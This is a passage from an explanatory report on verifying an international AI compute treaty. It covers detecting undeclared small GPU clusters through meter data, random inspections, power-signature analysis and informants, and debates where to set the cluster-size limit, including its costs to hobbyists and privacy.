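Detailed meter data can show when people are at home and when a business is operating, so searching everyone's records to find a few offenders is controversial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the searches in Sacramento. Parshall notes that US courts apply the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, less strictly to commercial customers than to homes, and that officials can sometimes inspect businesses under an administrative warrant. Parshall leaves open whether US law would permit a national search of meter data.

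Authorities searching electricity data could leave out homes, because a 16-chip cluster is very unlikely to be behind a household meter. They could also start with feeder data, which combine many customers and reveal little about any one of them, and ask for individual records only where something looks wrong. MIRI considers electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier for countries to share.

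### Random inspections

Electricity data cannot rule out every site. Parshall estimates that records alone would leave about 235,000 US sites where a 16-chip cluster could be present, and calculates how many an inspectorate would have to visit at random. The chance of missing every cluster is approximately:

chance of missing all = (1 − share of sites inspected)^(number of clusters)

Parshall's target is a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, assuming that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit its site. The published estimates are for large runs spread over many small clusters. The first row below applies the same formula to a single cluster.

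| Training compute (FLOP) | 16-chip clusters | Random inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 | 112,000 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,600 |

A larger run is easier to catch because it uses more clusters and inspectors need to find only one of them. They have to visit about a fifth of the candidate sites over two years for a 10^25 FLOP run, and about 2% for 10^26. Under less favourable assumptions about where clusters could be, Parshall's estimates rise to about 40,000 inspections a year for 10^25 FLOP and 6,700 for 10^26. These are still of the same order as OSHA's workload, or below it.

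Inspectors looking for a lone cluster have only one site to find, so to be 95% sure of finding it within two years, they would have to visit 95% of all sites, at nearly four times OSHA's yearly rate. If the run took a more realistic 2.7 years, they would need about 83,000 visits a year. With 30,000 visits a year, they would have a 26% chance of finding the cluster within two years and a 34% chance within 2.7. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable defence against runs of 10^25 FLOP and above, but a poor one against a 10^24 FLOP run on a single cluster.

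A chance of 26% might still deter some people. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which breaking the rules pays only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

At 26%, a penalty about three times as large as the gain would deter someone who weighs the two, but not someone who thinks a secret model is worth almost any risk.

Domestic authorities would have to carry out nearly all of these visits. MIRI's draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which an international team visits a suspected site within 24 hours. It allows at most 20 a year in each country, and the United States and China must both agree to each one. Twenty inspections a year are enough to follow up specific evidence, but far too few to search for small clusters at random.

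### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors know about a cluster, they may also be able to tell from its electricity use whether it is training a model or running a finished one. In a large training run, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Running a finished model for many users produces a more irregular pattern, because requests arrive at different times.

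Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) test whether a meter outside a data centre could detect training from the rhythm of its power use, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, so they also combine the results of many recordings before raising an alarm.

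The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so a smart meter that records every 15 minutes is 1,800 times too slow. Authorities could fit a suitable meter at a site they already suspect, but they could not use the method to search existing records. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other equipment and some ordinary uses of AI models can produce a regular cycle similar to the one the method detects.

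It is unclear how well this would work on 16 chips. The evidence comes from simulations of data centres. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single chip, the rhythm changed its power use by only about 0.4%, because a lone chip has no others to exchange results with. Sensors closer to the hardware may do better. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cable distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but fitting the probe requires access to the server.

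Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so even a clear sign of training would not prove a violation. But 16 H100s reach that threshold within about ten days, so an inspector who saw an undeclared cluster train for several weeks without a break would have good reason to ask for its logs.

### People who know about it

People can report violations that monitoring equipment doesn't detect. MIRI's draft would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, suppliers and their families, and would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against them. Countries would offer whistleblowers asylum. The authorities would also interview researchers, hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems.

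Governments are already trying something similar for export controls. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up an incentive programme for people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

A single small cluster, however, involves only its owner and perhaps a few others. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need a technician's hands-on attention about once a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 131 clusters of that size would need at least one or two people working full-time on repairs, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice something at each site.

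For the domestic search, MIRI rates whistleblowers, interviews and inspections as only somewhat useful at 16 chips. It rates mandatory reporting, payments to people who hand over their chips, undercover operations and black-market monitoring as very useful at that size. The first two depend on the owner's cooperation, and the others mostly catch chips while someone is buying or selling them. An uncooperative owner who bought the chips before the agreement would be hard to catch with any of the four.

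### How the chance of discovery adds up

If the chance of discovery is the same every month, the total chance is:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^(number of months)

If the monthly chance of discovery were 5%, the chance of remaining undiscovered for two years would be 0.95^24, or 29%, so the chance of discovery would be 71%. This rate and the others in the table are illustrative, and the run lengths are MIRI's estimates for 16 H100s.

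| Monthly chance of discovery | One week (10^22 FLOP) | 73 days (10^23 FLOP) | Two years (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 1% | 12% | 71% |
| 10% | 2% | 22% | 92% |

If there were one cluster among 235,000 sites, 30,000 random inspections a year would find it at close to the rate in the 1% row. To reach 5% or 10%, the authorities would also need electricity data, sales records or informants.

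A constant rate of discovery is a simplification, because the risk is probably highest at particular moments, such as when the authorities check old sales records or first screen the area's electricity data. A cluster that gets through those checks could run for a long time with little further risk, so its chance of discovery over two years may be lower than the chance calculated from a constant rate.

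At any plausible rate of discovery, the authorities would almost never interrupt a one-week run. They could enforce the 10^22 FLOP threshold on small clusters only afterwards, if they found the chips and if either the logs or the trained model still existed.

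## Where should the limit on undeclared clusters be drawn?

The right limit depends mainly on which training threshold it is meant to enforce. If training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned, a cluster at MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would take about two years to reach that threshold. Halving the limit would double that time, but it would also subject many more owners of ordinary servers and workstations to inspection. Other proposals set the limit anywhere from eight chips to around 100,000.

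### The limits that people have proposed

The lowest figure comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. They suggest a threshold "at the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024" (GPUs are chips such as the H100). Under their proposal, having nine in a garage would be illegal unless an international authority monitored them.

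The book's wording can be read in two ways. The H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so eight of them equal eight H100s. But Nvidia also announced the B200 that year, and eight of those equal about 18 H100s. The book's limit is therefore either half of MIRI's or slightly above it. The draft treaty on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents.

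President Biden's revoked executive order set the threshold at the other end of the range, 10^20 operations per second. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which lapsed soon after its introduction, used the same figure to define a "covered data center". Reaching that rate takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or 50,000 if 8-bit operations count.

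Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals in between. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would regulate clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would regulate those above 10^18 FLOP/s. The table converts both limits to numbers of H100s, using the chip's 16-bit peak, and shows how long clusters of those sizes would take to reach 10^24 FLOP under MIRI's assumptions of FP8 and 50% utilisation.

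| Cluster limit | Size in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, counting H100s or H200s | 8 | 1,463 days |
| MIRI | 16 | 731 days |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, counting B200s | 18 | 643 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | about 100 | 116 days |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 | 12 days |
| US executive order and Senate bill | 50,000–100,000 | 3–6 hours |

The larger limits look useless by this measure because they belong to proposals with higher training thresholds. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would both ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would need 32 years to reach that threshold, and one at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need 317 years. MIRI allows the fewest chips of the three, but a cluster at its limit would reach its threshold soonest, because MIRI would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute the other two allow.

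A cluster just below the US cluster threshold could reach the corresponding training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in two to three weeks. The cluster threshold was never intended to delay training.

### Why MIRI chose 16

Scher and colleagues' first reason is that 16 chips would take two years to reach the Strict Threshold. They think anything people can train on 16 chips in a realistic time probably poses little risk, as long as the agreement also stops research into better methods.

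The limit was also meant to avoid affecting ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old game consoles.

The last reason is that smaller clusters are harder to find. Even a limit of 16 may be too low to enforce. In its notes on the training thresholds, MIRI concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

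Sixteen is thus a compromise, since a lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce and worse for hobbyists. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to be lowered, for example to eight, and would leave that decision to the agreement's technical body.

A limit of eight would matter mainly for the Strict Threshold, because eight H100s can still reach the lower ones within five months.

### The case for a higher limit

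One reader of MIRI's proposal thought a limit of 16 chips was too strict and suggested 64. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and by the reader's calculation 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match them. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the reader proposed limiting undeclared clusters to a size that would need about 50 years to match them, which is roughly 630 H100s. The reader then divided by ten, in case better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, to get about 64.

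The calculation assumes 16-bit training. A member of MIRI's team pointed out in reply that FP8 doubles the speed, so the same reasoning gives a limit of 32 chips.

The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small for a 50-year plan. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, they would exceed it in about two years. Even at 1.5× a year, the slower rate that Rahman assumes under a treaty, they would exceed it in less than six years.

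The larger disagreement is about which training runs to prevent. The reader wanted to stop runs beyond the frontier of the day, while MIRI wants to stop runs well below it. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and that frontier models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. It notes that AI companies have said they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI compares continuing to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake hard.

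Someone who accepts MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP has little reason to accept a limit of 64 H100s, because a cluster that size would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. If the ban were set at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, the same cluster would take two years to reach it.

### If far less compute is enough

A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence. No authority could realistically prevent training on that scale, so the commenter concludes that policy should not depend on preventing it.

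The time formula shows how quickly a cluster limit becomes impractical. For each amount of compute, the table gives the largest cluster that would still need two years to reach it, again under MIRI's assumptions.

| Compute to keep two years away (FLOP) | Largest undeclared cluster (H100s) |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.0016 |
| 10^22 | 0.16 |
| 10^23 | 1.6 |
| 10^24 | 16 |
| 10^25 | 160 |
| 10^26 | 1,600 |

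For a training threshold of 10^20 FLOP, the limit would be lower than the speed of an ordinary laptop. For 10^22 FLOP, it would be about the speed of one RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022. If models trained with 10^22 FLOP became dangerous, governments would have to control gaming hardware or rely on something other than cluster size.

MIRI accepts part of this argument, describing its own thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. If that much compute is already enough, no limit on clusters will help, whether it is 16 chips or eight.

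A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that restricting personal computers would achieve little, because if people could train dangerous AI on a desktop, "we're done anyway".

Both comments are good arguments against relying on a cluster limit alone, but weaker arguments against having one at all. The limit still helps if superintelligence needs 10^25 FLOP or more, and nobody currently knows whether it does.

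### Gaming cards and workstations

Critics of the book worried about how a limit as low as eight GPUs would affect everyone else. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* contrasts that limit with the tens of thousands of GPUs that frontier runs use. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book's remedies "draconian", and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* lists the limit alongside the book's call to criminalise AI research.

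Some readers took "eight GPUs" to mean gaming cards. The book's online material says the H100 is tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than the processors in ordinary computers. A reader objected that this was the wrong comparison, since owners of gaming cards would reach the limit first. One of the material's writers agreed that an H100 is probably less than ten times faster than a top gaming card, and said that Nvidia's desktop AI cards are often within a factor of three of the H100. The writer expected those desktop cards to count as AI chips under a treaty.

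The same writer defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a way to judge how burdensome the treaty would be. The writer thought banning the best gaming cards would be "not so bad", but banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible.

The next table applies the rules to four Nvidia products released since the start of 2025. It uses each product's highest-scoring number format, without sparsity, and assumes that a limit of eight would also halve the permitted memory to 640 GB.

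| Product | H100-equivalents | Memory | Allowed at a limit of 16 | Allowed at a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 0.4 | 32 GB | 37 | 18 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | 0.5 | 96 GB | 13 | 6 |
| DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer | 0.13 | 128 GB, shared | 10 | 5 |
| DGX Station, a large desktop AI computer | 3.4 | about 250 GB | 4 | 2 |

No ordinary household comes near either limit, but some businesses do. MIRI's definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes, so a gaming café with 38 RTX 5090s might have to declare them to an international body. A design studio with 14 workstation cards might have to do the same, and seven cards would be enough if the limit were eight.

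The memory limit could cover clusters with little computing power. Together, eleven DGX Sparks compute more slowly than two H100s but hold 1,408 GB of memory, which is over the limit if their shared memory counts as accelerator memory. The draft does not specify whether it does. Exempting machines below a minimum speed would avoid this problem, but the exemption would have to be narrow enough that nobody could use it to build a large cluster from many slow machines.

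### Would the rules create a surveillance state?

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, against this charge. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. The essay compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which place heavy demands on manufacturers and pharmacies without putting most people under surveillance. It estimates that the chip industry would go from about an average level of regulation to being among the most regulated 5% of industries.

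The comparison works best for factories and large data centres, because there are few of them and large companies own them. It is less reassuring about a limit of eight or 16 chips. Scher and colleagues say that owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. They consider this acceptable because many companies already rent computing power in the cloud. But a hospital or law firm may have bought its own hardware to keep its data on the premises, and a lower limit would force more such owners to move their chips. In the United States, the Constitution would require the government to compensate owners if it took their chips.

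Another critic, who had advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses of AI chips while keeping other users' activities private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. If so, an authority that wants to know what a small cluster is doing also has to look at the owner's other work. This is a strong reason to keep the limit high enough to leave out most small organisations.

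Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody would need a licence for a laptop or phone. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to organise in secret. That estimate is for frontier models, but MIRI's ban starts at far less compute. At the speed Schultheis and Alistarh estimate for their gaming cards, about 106 RTX 4090s could perform 10^24 FLOP in two years. MIRI's memory limit would allow 53 of them to go undeclared, and those would take four years.

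### How a fixed limit ages

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of computing speed falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035. A gaming card at the RTX 5090's price would reach eight H100-equivalents after about eight years and 16 after about ten, so a single home computer could then exceed the limit.

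A treaty that restricted chip production would slow this down. If speed per dollar grew by only 6% a year, as Rahman assumes, the same cluster would still cost about $280,000 in 2035, and few hobbyists could afford it.

Regulators would have to raise the limit as consumer machines get faster, to keep leaving their owners alone, but lower it as algorithms improve, to keep undeclared clusters from training the same models. If both trends continued, no limit would achieve both aims for long.

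Plan A proposes regulating consumer hardware. If production were on course to reach about twice the current level, governments could cap it with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven boom. The permits would make computers more expensive. Redesigned chips would restrict what people can do with their own computers, but governments wouldn't have to inspect anyone's home.

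### What a lower limit would cost to enforce

If the law allows eight undeclared chips, hiding 16 is an offence in itself, so inspectors who found them would not also have to prove a prohibited training run. But a lower limit does not slow down anyone who ignores it, and someone willing to break the training ban can also hide chips.

A lower limit gives the authorities many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100. Lowering the limit from 10,000 H100s to 100 would therefore multiply the number of known sites by more than 20. A cluster of fewer than about 100 H100s could be in any of millions of ordinary commercial buildings.

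An evader who obeyed the lower limit at each site would have to split 16 chips between two sites, which gives inspectors two chances to find them. At 30,000 random inspections a year in the United States, this would raise the chance of finding at least one site within two years from 26% to 45%. But smaller clusters also fit into more buildings. If halving the limit doubled the number of possible sites, the chance would drop to 24%, slightly below the original 26%.

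These drawbacks apply mainly to chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips will still work at low limits. A treaty could therefore set a stricter limit for chips made after it took effect, and keep the limit at 16 for older ones whose locations the authorities may not know.

Scher and colleagues raise another option, which is to start with a high limit and lower it in stages as inspectors gain experience. They point to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But this approach would give a state that planned to cheat more time to split up its chips and hide them before the lower limit applied.
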